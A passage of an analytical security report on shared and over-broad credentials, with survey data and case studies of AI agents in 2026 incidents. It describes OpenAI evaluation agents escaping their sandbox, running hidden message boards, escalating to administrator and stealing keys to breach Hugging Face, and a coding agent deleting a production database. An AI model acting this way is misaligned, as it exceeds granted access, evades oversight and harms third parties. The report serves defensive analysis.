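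In a separate test, GitGuardian retried secrets that it had found and confirmed as working in 2022. Nearly 70% still worked in January 2025, and just over 64% in January 2026. GitGuardian's website reports that 66% of the secrets from 2023 still work, as do 70% of those from 2024 and 77% of those from 2025. Owners who revoke a leaked key apparently tend to do it early, and most of the remaining keys stay valid for years.

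The test is good evidence that people leave static keys in place even when they have the clearest reason to revoke them. GitGuardian automatically emails developers when it finds a secret in their public code, so many of the owners probably knew their keys had leaked. But a working key isn't necessarily dangerous, since it might belong to an abandoned test account with nothing in it. The sample also includes only keys that somebody published by accident, and their owners may manage credentials worse than an AI company's infrastructure team does.

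An expiry date can limit how long a leaked key stays useful. GitGuardian and Google studied a million leaked private keys and matched about 45,000 of them to certificates that web browsers trust. About half of the matched keys had a valid certificate when they leaked, but only 2,600 certificates were still valid in September 2025. Website certificates expire automatically, so many of these keys probably lost most of their value even if nobody noticed the leak.

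### Copies inside companies

GitGuardian also reports that long-lived secrets made up 60.4% of the problems its management software flagged among customers' credentials. The figure leaves out credentials without a problem, so it isn't the share of programs or accounts that had a long-lived secret. Another 15.6% of the problems were duplicated secrets, where the same credential turned up in more than one place. That is closer to a measure of sharing, but it can include a workload that stores two copies of its own key and leave out 1,000 containers that fetch a shared key from one place.

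Every container started from an image gets the credentials stored in that image, so 100 containers can share one credential. GitGuardian searched image collections that their owners had accidentally left open to the internet and found secrets in 18% of the images. About 15% of the 23,000 secrets it found worked. Companies that leave their image collections open may be unusually careless, so the 18% figure could be too high for companies in general.

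The same report analyses data from Shai-Hulud 2, an attack that hid malicious code in software packages and collected secrets from the machines that installed them. GitGuardian examined 6,943 of these machines, 59% of which were automated systems for building and testing software. It found 33,185 different secrets, of which at least 3,760 still worked. On average, each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine. About 30% of the machines held more than ten secrets, and 5% held more than 100.

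All of these machines had installed an infected package, so they weren't a random sample. But the numbers show how quickly a workload's blast radius can grow on an ordinary build machine. An agent that could read every file on one might find dozens of credentials that nobody meant to give it.

### Surveys of security leaders

Teleport's *The 2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey* (2026) asked companies about the access they give to AI systems. Teleport sells software that replaces static credentials with short-lived ones. It hired Eleven Market Research, which held telephone interviews in December 2025 with 205 security and infrastructure leaders at organisations with at least 500 employees. The leaders were in the United States, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates*.

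In the survey, 67% of organisations said they relied heavily on static credentials, and 70% said their AI systems had more access than a person doing the same job would get. Overall, 35% reported a confirmed AI-related incident and another 24% suspected one. Teleport combined confirmed and suspected incidents and compared the rates for different groups.

| Organisations compared | Incident rate in the first group | Incident rate in the second group |
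|---|---|---|
| AI has more access than it needs / only what it needs | 76% | 17% |
| High / low reliance on static credentials | 67% | 47% |
| Confident / neutral or not confident about their use of AI | 72% | 33% |

The overall incident rate of 59% is consistent with about 70% of the organisations having excessive access. That would leave about 60 in the other group, about ten of which reported an incident. One more incident would have raised that group's 17% rate by nearly two points, but chance is very unlikely to explain a gap of 59 points between the groups.

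In *2026 Research*, an article on Teleport's blog, Pitts (2026) concludes that giving AI systems only the access they need can reduce incidents by a factor of up to 4.5. The underlying survey can't establish this, because it compares organisations that may differ in many other ways. A company that uses AI for more tasks will probably give it more access, and will also have more opportunities for something to go wrong. Pitts uses a similar argument to explain why confident organisations had more incidents, suggesting they were more likely to have deployed complex systems they hadn't yet secured. The same explanation could account for much of the difference in incidents between companies that give AI more access and those that give it less.

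Earlier incidents may also have influenced the answers, since a security leader whose company has just had an incident is more likely to decide that the AI system had too much access. An "AI-related incident" also need not involve a credential, since an AI system can damage a service by making a bad change that it was authorized to make.

The 20-point difference for static credentials is weaker evidence. The difference for confidence is about twice as large, and nobody concludes from it that making security teams less confident would help. Teleport also asked about static credentials in general, not shared ones, and a company can rely heavily on static credentials while giving each workload its own.

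Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Identity Security Landscape* (2026), a survey of 2,930 security leaders by another security vendor, reports that machine identities outnumber human ones by 109 to 1. The ratio gives some idea of how many credentials large organisations have to manage, but it is a poor guide to how safely they manage them. A team that replaced one shared account with 1,000 separate ones would raise its ratio while making its workloads easier to trace and stop.

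## Case report: OpenAI's shared package-repository credential

On 26 August 2026, OpenAI published a detailed technical report on an incident involving a shared credential. In July, agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment through OpenAI's package mirror, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. For almost eight weeks before the escape, agents had been using the mirror's shared credential to leave each other messages.

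The mirror ran Artifactory, a program made by the company JFrog, on OpenAI's own machines. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) notes that monitoring and updates take more effort for customers who host the software themselves.

### From one file to a message board

The earliest known write came on 20 April, when an agent put a file on Artifactory. OpenAI doesn't describe the file or the task.

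On 8 May, another agent accidentally wrote a file to the Artifactory server. During a training run, the agent had to complete a spreadsheet using documents on Google Drive, but OpenAI had blocked its internet access. It tried to make Artifactory fetch the documents, which failed but left the file behind. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) starts with this attempt because OpenAI's staff did so in a talk at the Black Hat security conference. OpenAI's report, published three weeks after the talk, dates the first write to 18 days before this attempt.

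The first request to other agents came on 12 May, when an agent in another training run needed a protein database file that OpenAI had left out by mistake. It reasoned that another agent might have the file and left a note on Artifactory asking for a copy. The next day, other agents exploring Artifactory found notes like this one and began to add their own. The notes grew into a message board, which SC Media (2026) reports was open to agents running different models and taking different tests. OpenAI had meant most of these agents to work in isolation.

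OpenAI found that the agents built this board using the shared credential, without exploiting any vulnerability. OpenAI had given them the credential to install packages, but it also let them upload files that its other holders could read. JFrog concluded that agents can use even a leftover upload credential as shared memory.

The upload permission mattered more than sharing the credential. Agents with individual credentials that allowed uploads could still have left the same notes, although OpenAI could have identified the first few agents to do so and cut off their access.

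### From the shared credential to administrator

By 26 May, agents had used information partly drawn from the message board to find a flaw that made Artifactory send requests to the internet for them. The credential didn't give agents internet access, but it helped them share what they had learned about getting it.

On the same day, some agents used a web cache, a separate service through which OpenAI gave certain workloads limited internet access. They found six Hugging Face user tokens that their owners had exposed publicly, and used them to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI has no evidence that this activity is connected to the July break-in, but it shows that an agent that can search the web can find and use leaked bearer tokens.

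The board also connected agents that never ran at the same time. On 11 June, OpenAI began training a new and highly persistent model, and Willison points out that it could benefit from notes left by earlier models. On 17 June, agents exchanged the first confirmed two-way messages on a second Artifactory server.

On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, exchanged the ordinary shared credential for an administrator's token by using a flaw in how Artifactory renewed tokens. Within 22 minutes, they had created two administrator accounts that would keep working even if someone revoked the token. By 29 June, agents could run their own commands on the Artifactory server.

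JFrog's security advisory describes a renewal flaw that let any non-administrator obtain an administrator's token, so an individual credential would probably have been as good a starting point as a shared one. Blocking the renewal function for research workloads would have closed this route.

### Warnings before the outage

In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet, but the shared credential stayed in use.

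A second warning came on 27 June, the day after agents gained administrator access. A security tool reported that something in the research environment was searching other machines for open network services. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue, and the shared credential kept working for another eight days.

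The decision on 27 June only weakly supports the prediction that engineers will hesitate to revoke a shared credential. The responders identified the evaluation responsible, and OpenAI doesn't say that anyone considered revoking the credential or worried about the consequences. The responders may have underestimated what the agents were doing.

Late on 4 July, the agents' traffic overloaded Artifactory and it went down. While restoring it the next day, responders found an account and repositories that nobody had authorised. OpenAI took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Revoking them caused little extra disruption because the mirror was going offline anyway.

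The flyingpenguin blog post *Black Hat OpenAI Presentation Digs a Deeper Hole* complained that OpenAI had discovered the board through an outage, not monitoring. OpenAI's later report shows that monitoring had in fact led responders to the board a week before the outage, but the leaders who handled the July incident didn't know about the board or understand its significance.

### Removing the credential

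On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory (which also erased the messages), stopped giving the shared credential to new workloads, blocked the vulnerable renewal function and restricted the requests that agents could send. OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), and cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July.

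These changes created a natural experiment in which similar agents took similar tests with the same kind of mirror, but without the shared credential. On 8 July the agents opened a second message board, where they wrote their messages in folder names. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that an agent created the board with unauthenticated requests, meaning that Artifactory required no credential.

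The table compares how long agents took to gain each kind of access before and after the changes.

| What agents gained | Time from the first known file (20 April) | Time from the rebuild (6 July) |
|---|---|---|
| A message board | 22 days | 63 hours |
| Internet access through Artifactory | 36 days | 47 hours |
| Administrator access | 67 days | 7 days |

The second board shows that agents didn't need the shared credential to communicate. In May they used the credential, which was enough by itself, but by July they had another way to write to the mirror, and removing the credential didn't block it.

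The comparison can't show that removing the credential had no effect, because OpenAI changed several things at once and the agents had changed too. The agents that opened the second board had trained while the first board and the internet route existed, so they may have known what to look for. That probably explains much of the difference in speed. Nobody has published a count of the messages on the first board, so there is no way to tell whether removing the credential made communication harder or rarer.

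How much the shared credential mattered also depends on whether the unauthenticated route was already open in May, which OpenAI doesn't say. If it was, agents without the credential might have found it then, and removing the credential earlier would only have delayed them. If the route opened with the rebuild, the credential may have been essential to the first board.

It also doesn't explain why the route was open. Artifactory has a setting called Anonymous Access, which lets callers in without a credential. According to a blog post by ToolsLib (2026), the setting is off by default, and JFrog warns in its release notes that several flaws could combine into a critical attack when it is on. OpenAI may have turned it on, since the containers presumably still had to install packages after losing their credential, and anonymous access would have been the easiest way to let them. But JFrog also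 lists a flaw that could give a caller an anonymous user's token even with the setting off, so the agents may have used that flaw instead.

Anonymous access has most of the disadvantages of a shared credential, and some are worse. The service cannot distinguish between callers, and engineers have no credential to revoke. Replacing a shared token with anonymous access therefore makes it no easier to trace or stop a workload.

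flyingpenguin argued that the second board proves the agents' write access survived the rebuild. That is correct if it means that agents could still write to Artifactory, but they no longer did so with the credential OpenAI had given them.

### The size of the second board

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the second board with help from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents that took part between 8 and 13 July and more than 70,000 messages and files. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours of the first message. The agents had also opened a smaller board about five hours earlier.

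OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, so only a small minority joined the board. Still, any two of the 1,200 agents that joined could communicate through it, which made 719,400 possible pairs.

The board required no credentials and anyone could post under any name, so the agents could not be sure who had written a message. At least 19 of them in effect created individual credentials by publishing cryptographic keys that others could use to verify their messages. These agents had sent 429 signed messages by the end of 13 July.

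### One-year tokens and other people's keys

On 9 July, agents acting as anonymous users obtained one-year access tokens from Artifactory. OpenAI had rebuilt the server and removed the shared credential three days earlier. Removing a credential from the containers does little good if the service will issue a new one to any caller.

The tokens' lifetime probably made little difference in this case. OpenAI blocked its research workloads from Artifactory on 20 July, when the tokens still had almost a year left. If they had lasted only an hour, the agents could presumably have requested new ones in the same way. The lifetime would have mattered more if OpenAI had closed the anonymous route but kept the server running, because the tokens might then have worked until July 2027.

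Agents later had Artifactory tokens again, but their attempts to turn these into administrator tokens failed, although similar attempts had succeeded in June. OpenAI therefore probably gained more protection from blocking the renewal function than from removing the shared credential. The evidence is not conclusive, because an anonymous user's token may have had fewer permissions than the shared one.

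Agents also used the board to share other people's credentials. On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset, confirmed that they gave write access, and posted them for the other agents. The next day, agents posted credentials they had taken from Hugging Face's production systems during the break-in. A credential that one agent found was now available to hundreds of others, including agents in separate evaluations that started later.

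Agents found another leaked credential in a public archive of text posts. It belonged to a customer of a company that OpenAI calls Organization 1. From 9 to 13 July, the agents used the customer's account to store files, stolen credentials and material for attacks. OpenAI found no evidence that the agents affected Organization 1 beyond this account.

### The leftover signing key

Agents regained administrator access on 13 July. They used a new flaw to run commands on the Artifactory server, copied the key it used to sign tokens, and forged an administrator's token. Artifactory accepted the forged token because its signature was valid.

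On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found the signing key in a part of Artifactory's cache that anyone could read. Earlier agents had left it there along with code for forging tokens. The new agents used the key and code to make an administrator token. They could make another whenever they wanted, so they didn't have to repeat the original break-in or hide software on the server to keep their access.

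The signing key still worked six days after the theft because OpenAI hadn't yet detected the theft and replaced the key. Giving each container its own short-lived token would not have helped at this stage, since anyone with the signing key could still forge an administrator's token. OpenAI could have stopped the forgeries by replacing the key or shutting down the server.

Agents found many more credentials on 19 July. They took full control of the machine beneath Artifactory and got cloud credentials from its metadata service, according to Willison's report on OpenAI's talk. They also exploited Kubernetes service accounts with excessive permissions. They used credentials from a compromised machine to read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud secrets manager, including some for the company's security monitoring tool. They eventually gained administrator access to a Kubernetes cluster that supported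 the research environment.

This is the same kind of snowball that Dunagan and colleagues mapped in a Windows network. OpenAI had withdrawn the shared mirror credential two weeks earlier, so the credential played no direct part. The damage on 19 July depended much more on what the mirror's machine and the service accounts could do.

### Detection and clean-up

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool reported unusual calls made with the credentials of Artifactory's cloud roles, and this alert finally led OpenAI to stop the evaluation. The calls were probably easier to notice because a package mirror normally makes a fairly predictable set of calls. The agents' early notes had been harder to spot among package requests, because both were made with a credential that many workloads shared.

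Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents had read the 956 secrets and created another Artifactory administrator account. OpenAI deleted that account about eight hours after they created it.

In the first hours of 20 July, responders disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. Revoking the original shared credential would not have disabled these accounts.

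OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files that agents had stored in the Organization 1 account, and contacted Hugging Face on 20 July so that it could replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after detecting a break-in, which it had disclosed four days earlier. Because the same credentials appeared in both investigations, the companies realised that they might be investigating the same incident.

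Reconstructing the rest took much longer. In early August, OpenAI was still using AI to go through more than 7 billion logs, according to SC Media. Individual credentials for Artifactory would probably have made part of this work easier, but OpenAI doesn't say how much of the difficulty came from the shared credential.

### Flaws, broken tasks and training

The shared credential let agents write the first messages, but it doesn't explain why they did so. The known cases from May began with tasks that OpenAI had accidentally made impossible, because the agent lacked a file or the internet access to fetch one. Discussion on the July board was also mostly about tasks that no model had solved. Agents with tasks they could complete might have used the credential only to install packages.

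Agents gained most of their access beyond messaging through software flaws. They needed one flaw to reach the internet in May, another to become administrators in June and a third to steal the signing key in July. On 9 July, they also used a flaw to replace a trusted container image in Artifactory's cache with one of their own. Any other workload that downloaded the image would have run the agents' code, but OpenAI found no sign that any did.

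JFrog says that OpenAI was running a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event. Within another week, agents had found at least two more flaws that nobody had known about. Because a fully patched mirror can still have unknown flaws, its operator also has to limit what someone who takes it over can reach.

Training made the agents more likely to look for these opportunities. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and believes that some of them generalised from this to improvised channels. In rare cases, agents without the tool communicated through shared infrastructure during training, and training reinforced this behaviour. In one training run that contributed to the main model behind the July events, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly constant, but the rate of serious cases, such as sharing data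 with other agents, rose sharply.

The credential may also have contributed to the agents' use of Artifactory as a message board during the July evaluation. Agents in training had permission to write to a mirror that other agents could read, so some of them could learn that leaving messages was useful. OpenAI thinks this experience probably made the idea more obvious during the evaluation. If so, an overly broad credential can continue to affect a model's behavior after it is revoked, because the model keeps what it learned while it had access.

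### OpenAI's plan of action

OpenAI immediately made much larger changes than it had on 5 July. On 20 July it cut off research workloads' access to Artifactory, and it later removed Artifactory from the research environment. It also required every workload there to run inside a small virtual machine and at first blocked all outgoing network traffic from the workloads.

OpenAI's longer-term plan covers security, training, incident response and monitoring of models' reasoning. The security part consists mainly of network isolation, stronger sandboxes, automated testing and better monitoring. Two separate layers of network controls prevent high-risk workloads from reaching the internet, either directly or through another service. OpenAI will isolate, restrict or replace the supporting services that workloads can still reach.

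The plan does not commit OpenAI to giving each workload its own credential, shortening credential lifetimes or narrowing service account permissions. OpenAI does say that fundamentals such as least privilege and strong authentication remain vital, and it plans to stop workloads and compromised services from changing their own network boundaries. That would limit one use of stolen credentials, since agents used some on 19 July to create public entry points into OpenAI's cloud environment. OpenAI may also be making credential changes it has not announced.

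There are good reasons to put isolation first. Individual credentials would not have fixed any of Artifactory's flaws, and OpenAI no longer has a shared Artifactory credential to replace in this environment. A strict network boundary can also contain an agent that has found a credential nobody knew about. Training may help too, and OpenAI is developing exercises that teach models to stay within their permissions even when they find exposed credentials.

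Research workloads will still need packages and data, and the services that provide them will have to control who may write and whose files each workload may read. OpenAI is also building a tool that can stop evaluations by workload type, agent type or task. The tool would have helped on 27 June, when responders knew which evaluation was causing the trouble. To stop a single container, they would also need logs that identify each container.

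## Case report: Hugging Face's shared cluster credential

OpenAI stopped giving its workloads the shared mirror credential on 5 and 6 July 2026. On 11 July its agents found a much more powerful shared credential at Hugging Face, where they were looking for the answers to their cybersecurity test. By then they could run commands in one of Hugging Face's workers, the programs that prepare uploaded datasets for display on its website. OpenAI reports that the agents went from that worker to administrator access across several Kubernetes clusters in under 13 hours.

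Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), a timeline published on 27 July, reconstructs about 17,600 of the agents' actions. The agents took 7,677 of those actions on 11 July, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026) quotes the timeline step by step. Delinea sells software that controls access to companies' systems, so it has an interest in presenting the break-in as a failure of access control. OpenAI's separate account supports the main steps but differs on several details.

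### From one worker to 136 keys

The worker ran in a pod on Amazon's managed Kubernetes service. Its environment variables, the settings a program receives when it starts, included cloud keys and a static password for an internal database. The agents used the worker's service account token to contact the cluster's API server, but the token gave them much less authority than the credentials they obtained next.

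The agents got temporary credentials for the machine running the pod from the cloud's metadata service and used them to log in to the cluster as that machine. Kubernetes lets a machine request service account tokens so that the machine can supply them to the pods it runs. The agents requested tokens for the storage driver, which attaches disks to pods, and received ones that lasted 24 hours.

Hugging Face had given the storage driver permission to create pods anywhere in the cluster and had no rule against pods with full access to the machine underneath. The agents created such a pod and took control of the machine. trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* (2026) describes how they then spread to eleven machines. Six minutes after taking control of the first machine, they logged in to the internal database with the static password. Hugging Face found no sign that they changed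 anything there or copied large amounts of data.

Between 20:23 and 21:32 UTC, the agents read the cluster's Secrets. One Secret held 136 keys, and a single read returned all of them because Kubernetes checks permission for a whole Secret at once. In its timeline, Hugging Face traces everything the agents did for the rest of that day and the next back to this read. Amazon's service encrypts Secrets on disk by default, as trackr.live points out, but this didn't help because the API server decrypts them for any caller with permission to read them.

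One of the 136 keys let new devices join Hugging Face's private network. The agents used it 181 times, whereas a single-use key would have let in only one device. The devices they added could reach the internal machines that build and test Hugging Face's code. OpenAI says this also let the agents bypass the network protections on Hugging Face's code repositories, four of which they downloaded.

### One credential for many clusters

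Another of the keys belonged to a connector, an internal service that passes requests to Hugging Face's clusters. Hugging Face had given the connector one credential for all the clusters. It had also put the connector in system:masters, a built-in Kubernetes group whose members can do anything in a cluster. Delinea quotes Hugging Face admitting that it had set this up wrongly.

The agents used the credential at 22:43 UTC on a Saturday. A single request returned a list of every cluster behind the connector, with the addresses and certificates needed to connect. Within one second, the agents had full administrator rights on two clusters. The same credential worked on every cluster with the same setup, and the agents reached most of them. OpenAI puts the list at about 54 destinations, but neither company says the agents entered all of them.

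Sharing the credential and giving it administrator rights were separate mistakes. If the shared credential had only allowed listing each cluster's contents, the agents could have seen what was in the clusters but not created pods in them. An administrator credential for one cluster would have given them complete control of only that cluster.

Separate credentials for each cluster would also have needed separate storage. If Hugging Face had kept them all in the Secret with 136 keys, the agents would have obtained every one in the same read. If each cluster had stored only its own credential, the agents would have had to break into the clusters one at a time or find another route between them.

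Delinea argues that shared machine credentials destroy both least privilege and attribution. The break-in is strong evidence for the claim about least privilege, but weaker evidence for the claim about attribution. Hugging Face's monitoring connected the suspicious signals but failed to raise the alert's priority or call the engineer on duty. That failure would have delayed the response even if each cluster had its own credential.

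### An agent with a more limited credential

Another agent in the same incident gained much less access. It ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI also offers to customers, and obtained temporary credentials for the machine hosting a different worker. OpenAI says these credentials let the agent read information about that machine and its pod. Kubernetes denied the agent's attempts to list more of the cluster or read its Secrets.

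| Action | Temporary credential for one machine | Shared connector credential |
|---|---|---|
| Read information about that machine and its pod | Allowed | Allowed |
| Look beyond that machine | Refused | Listed about 54 destinations |
| Read the cluster's Secrets | Refused | Allowed by its administrator rights |

Both credentials were valid, and Kubernetes correctly applied the permissions of each. They therefore gave direct access to different resources because their scopes differed. The machine's credential was short-lived, but that did not cause the refusals, because it had not yet expired when the agent made those requests.

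But the comparison can't show that limiting a credential to one machine is enough to contain an agent. Early on, the agents that became administrators used the same kind of credential to request tokens for the storage driver, which had much broader permissions, rather than to read the Secrets directly. OpenAI doesn't say whether the GPT-5.6 agent tried this. Most of the break-in was also carried out by a different model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent.

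The machine's credential therefore exposed much more of the cluster than its own permissions covered, because it led to the storage driver's account and through that to the rest of the cluster. To make the credential safe, Hugging Face also had to limit the accounts whose tokens it could be used to obtain.

The machine's permissions in Amazon's cloud were narrower and limited the agents more effectively. Anzenna, a security company, reports that Amazon refused every change the agents tried to make with them. According to Delinea, the agents made all their destructive requests as dry runs, which test whether an action would be allowed without carrying it out. The refusals still show that the permissions were narrow, but the destructive requests would have done no damage even if Amazon had allowed them.

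A network restriction also protected Hugging Face's main database by allowing connections only from approved locations. Anzenna says the agents' two attempts to connect timed out. The internal database had no such protection against a compromised worker, so the static password was enough to connect.

### Credentials passed between runs

The agents used a message board to share what they found, so they didn't each have to repeat this work. On 10 July, one agent posted the 14 exposed user tokens, which had write access, so any of the others could use them to upload files to Hugging Face as the tokens' owners. Without the tokens, the agents would have needed their own accounts. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* reports that some agents tried to build programs to pass the human-verification tests for signing up.

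At 04:38 UTC on 11 July, an agent first obtained the environment variables of a worker in Hugging Face's production systems. By 05:04, credentials from those systems were also on the message board. OpenAI dates the first command an agent ran on a worker to 11 hours later, so the agents were sharing production credentials before they could run their own code at Hugging Face.

One GPT-5.6 agent took a production credential from the board and used it to read ten protected rows of a model evaluation dataset, without needing to break into a worker. Another run used a shared credential to obtain keys for Hugging Face's cloud storage, then posted a message confirming that the keys worked and naming the storage area they opened.

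The agents also passed credentials through Hugging Face itself. Each time their control program started on a worker, it uploaded the machine's temporary credentials to a dataset that was public at the time. A separate run later read four of the files the workers had uploaded, which contained output from the workers, the cloud and a database. Other agents published encrypted copies of the cluster's Secrets, which further runs downloaded and decrypted.

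This made it much harder to contain the agents by stopping individual runs. If OpenAI had stopped the agent that first stole a credential, others could have kept using it until it expired or Hugging Face revoked it. The temporary credentials would have expired fairly soon, but the control program uploaded new ones whenever it started on another worker.

### Tokens made with a stolen key

The agents also took a signing key from Hugging Face's Secrets. They used it to make their own short-lived identity tokens, which they could replace at will.

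The key didn't necessarily give access to every Hugging Face service, since a correctly signed token can still lack permission. According to trackr.live, Hugging Face established only that the forged tokens worked on the services the agents targeted.

The two companies disagree about what the agents read with the forged tokens. According to Delinea, Hugging Face saw the agents read only their own private datasets. OpenAI says that on 12 July an agent used a forged token to download a 731 MB private file from a user's account. The file belonged to CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, and a copy reached OpenAI's research environment later that day. OpenAI's version is probably more complete on this point because it published its report a month after Hugging Face's timeline and its investigators could trace files arriving in its own systems.

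A credential for Hugging Face's source code gave the agents permission to change a small number of internal repositories. On 13 July, they edited one and opened a draft pull request, a proposal to merge a change into the main code. trackr.live says that a policy limiting what the build system could run blocked malicious changes to its scripts. OpenAI adds that the agents got the build system to contact an outside address. Both say that no change reached production.

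The agents did far less damage than their credentials allowed. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's finding that the only customer content they accessed was five datasets, apparently related to the tests. Delinea is mistaken to call the blast radius narrow on this basis, because the term covers what the agents could have done, not only what they did. An agent with administrator rights could have deleted whole clusters, but these agents were looking for test answers and had little reason to.

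### Where the companies' accounts differ

The companies also disagree about how the agents obtained the connector credential and how much access it gave them.

| Event | Hugging Face's account | OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| First commands in a worker | 10:10 UTC on 11 July | 16:07 UTC on 11 July |
| Machines under the agents' control | Eleven | At least one |
| Route to the connector credential | Control of a machine and 24-hour tokens | A worker's service account token |
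| First use of the connector credential | 22:43 UTC on 11 July | Around midnight |
| Access to clusters | Administrator on two within a second, then on most of those with the same setup | Administrator-equivalent on one, and new pods in two connected clusters |

Some of these differences may come from the records each company had. Hugging Face could examine its own machines and clusters, while OpenAI could examine its agents' reasoning and commands. Many agents were also working at once, so each company may have identified a different agent as the first to take a particular step.

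The agents first used the connector credential about six and a half hours after the 16:07 command, or about twelve and a half hours after the 10:10 command, so the figure of under 13 hours fits either starting time. In both cases, a 24-hour token would have stayed valid for the whole escalation from one worker to administrator.

OpenAI's cluster count seems to cover only the access that its agents demonstrably used. It describes their use of the connector credential as "administrator-equivalent, read-only inventory access", which suggests that they had an administrator's authority but at that point used it only to see what was there. Hugging Face's figure is the better guide to the blast radius, because the company set up the credential and knows what it permitted. OpenAI's summary of the episode also refers to administrator access across multiple clusters.

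How the agents reached the connector credential matters more, because it determines which repairs would have protected it. If Hugging Face is right, the agents first had to use the metadata service and the storage driver's broad permissions, so removing either would have blocked that route. If OpenAI is right that a worker's own token could be used to read the credential, the agents needed neither, and Hugging Face would also have had to stop its workers from reading that Secret. However, OpenAI may be using "a worker's token" loosely to mean one of the tokens that agents requested from a compromised worker.

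### Repairs

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) says the company closed the flaws that had let the agents in and rebuilt the compromised machines. The company revoked and replaced the affected credentials, and began replacing others as a precaution. It also introduced stricter rules on which pods its clusters will run, and changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches an engineer within minutes on any day of the week. It advised users to replace their access tokens.

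Hugging Face has also blocked all its pods from the metadata service. Delinea considers this the most valuable fix in the chain, and it requires only a configuration change. The weakness was well known. Rancher's *Kubernetes Security Best Practices* warns of it on Amazon's, Microsoft's, Google's and DigitalOcean's clouds.

trackr.live instead singles out the storage driver's permission to create pods as the authorisation mistake that cost the most. On Hugging Face's account of the route, both judgments are reasonable, because the agents needed both weaknesses. Blocking the metadata service is simpler, but narrowing the storage driver's permissions would also protect against an intruder who gets its token in some other way. The new rules for pods add another barrier, as long as they reject pods with full access to the machine. They would do little against someone who already had the connector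 credential, since an administrator can switch such rules off.

Replacing the stolen credentials stops the copies on the message board from working, but if the connector's new credential were also shared across clusters and had full administrator rights, anyone who stole it could do just as much with it. A lasting repair would give each cluster its own connector credential, store it only in that cluster and limit its permissions to those the connector needs.

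Hugging Face also replaced the stolen signing key. trackr.live points out that the change doesn't take effect everywhere at once, because services often keep a copy of the public key they use to check signatures. A service continues to accept forged tokens until it drops the old key or the tokens expire. Some services refresh their copies only every few hours.

Workload identity could replace the cloud keys and database password in the worker's environment. The worker would prove its identity and receive short-lived credentials for the services it needed. An agent running commands inside the worker could still request those credentials, just as the agents requested tokens for the storage driver. But if the credentials that agents posted at 05:04 on 11 July had lasted an hour, they would have expired about ten hours before OpenAI's first recorded command on a worker. Agents in other runs would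 have had to steal new ones instead of copying those on the board.

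## Case reports: single tokens with more authority than the task needed

The main credentials in the July 2026 cases were both shared and too powerful, which makes it hard to separate the harm each mistake caused. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted a company's production database with one token it found in a file. Sharing between workloads played no part in that case, so the effects of scope and lifetime are easier to see.

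### A domain token that could delete a database

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car rental businesses to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. It kept its data with Railway, a cloud hosting company. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion of that data to 24 April 2026. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

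The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it encountered a credential mismatch. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume (a virtual disk). This required a Railway token, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to its task. A single request to Railway then deleted the production volume and the backups Railway kept with it. Crane says this took nine seconds.

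Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses that lead to PocketOS's services. He hadn't known it could also delete volumes, and says he would never have stored it if he had.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, but nobody disputes that the agent had been given written instructions against destructive actions. Crane concluded that such instructions are only advice, and that the service receiving the request has to enforce the limits.

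On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental businesses that had no record of their bookings. The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old, so he spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the missing data. Railway later recovered all the data, according to its reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* by Mahmoud Abdelwahab. It keeps separate copies at another site in case of disasters.

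### Railway's token scopes before and after

Crane wrote that every Railway token was "effectively root" and that customers couldn't limit a token's access by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replied that Railway had four levels of access and that PocketOS's token had the broadest.

| Type of token | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Account | Everything its owner can do, in every workspace they belong to |
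| Workspace | Everything in one workspace |
| Project | One project, or one environment within it |
| OAuth | Whatever permissions a user has granted to an outside application |

Crane was therefore wrong about environments and resources, although Abdelwahab admits that Railway's token creation page didn't make the right choice obvious and that the easiest path gave too much access. Crane was largely right about operations. Railway's documentation describes no way to limit an account, workspace or project token to managing domains.

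A narrower token might not have saved the database. A project token for staging would have protected the production volume, but Crane may have needed a production token because a company's custom domains usually lead to its production services. Nothing in the documentation suggests that a production token would be unable to delete a production volume.

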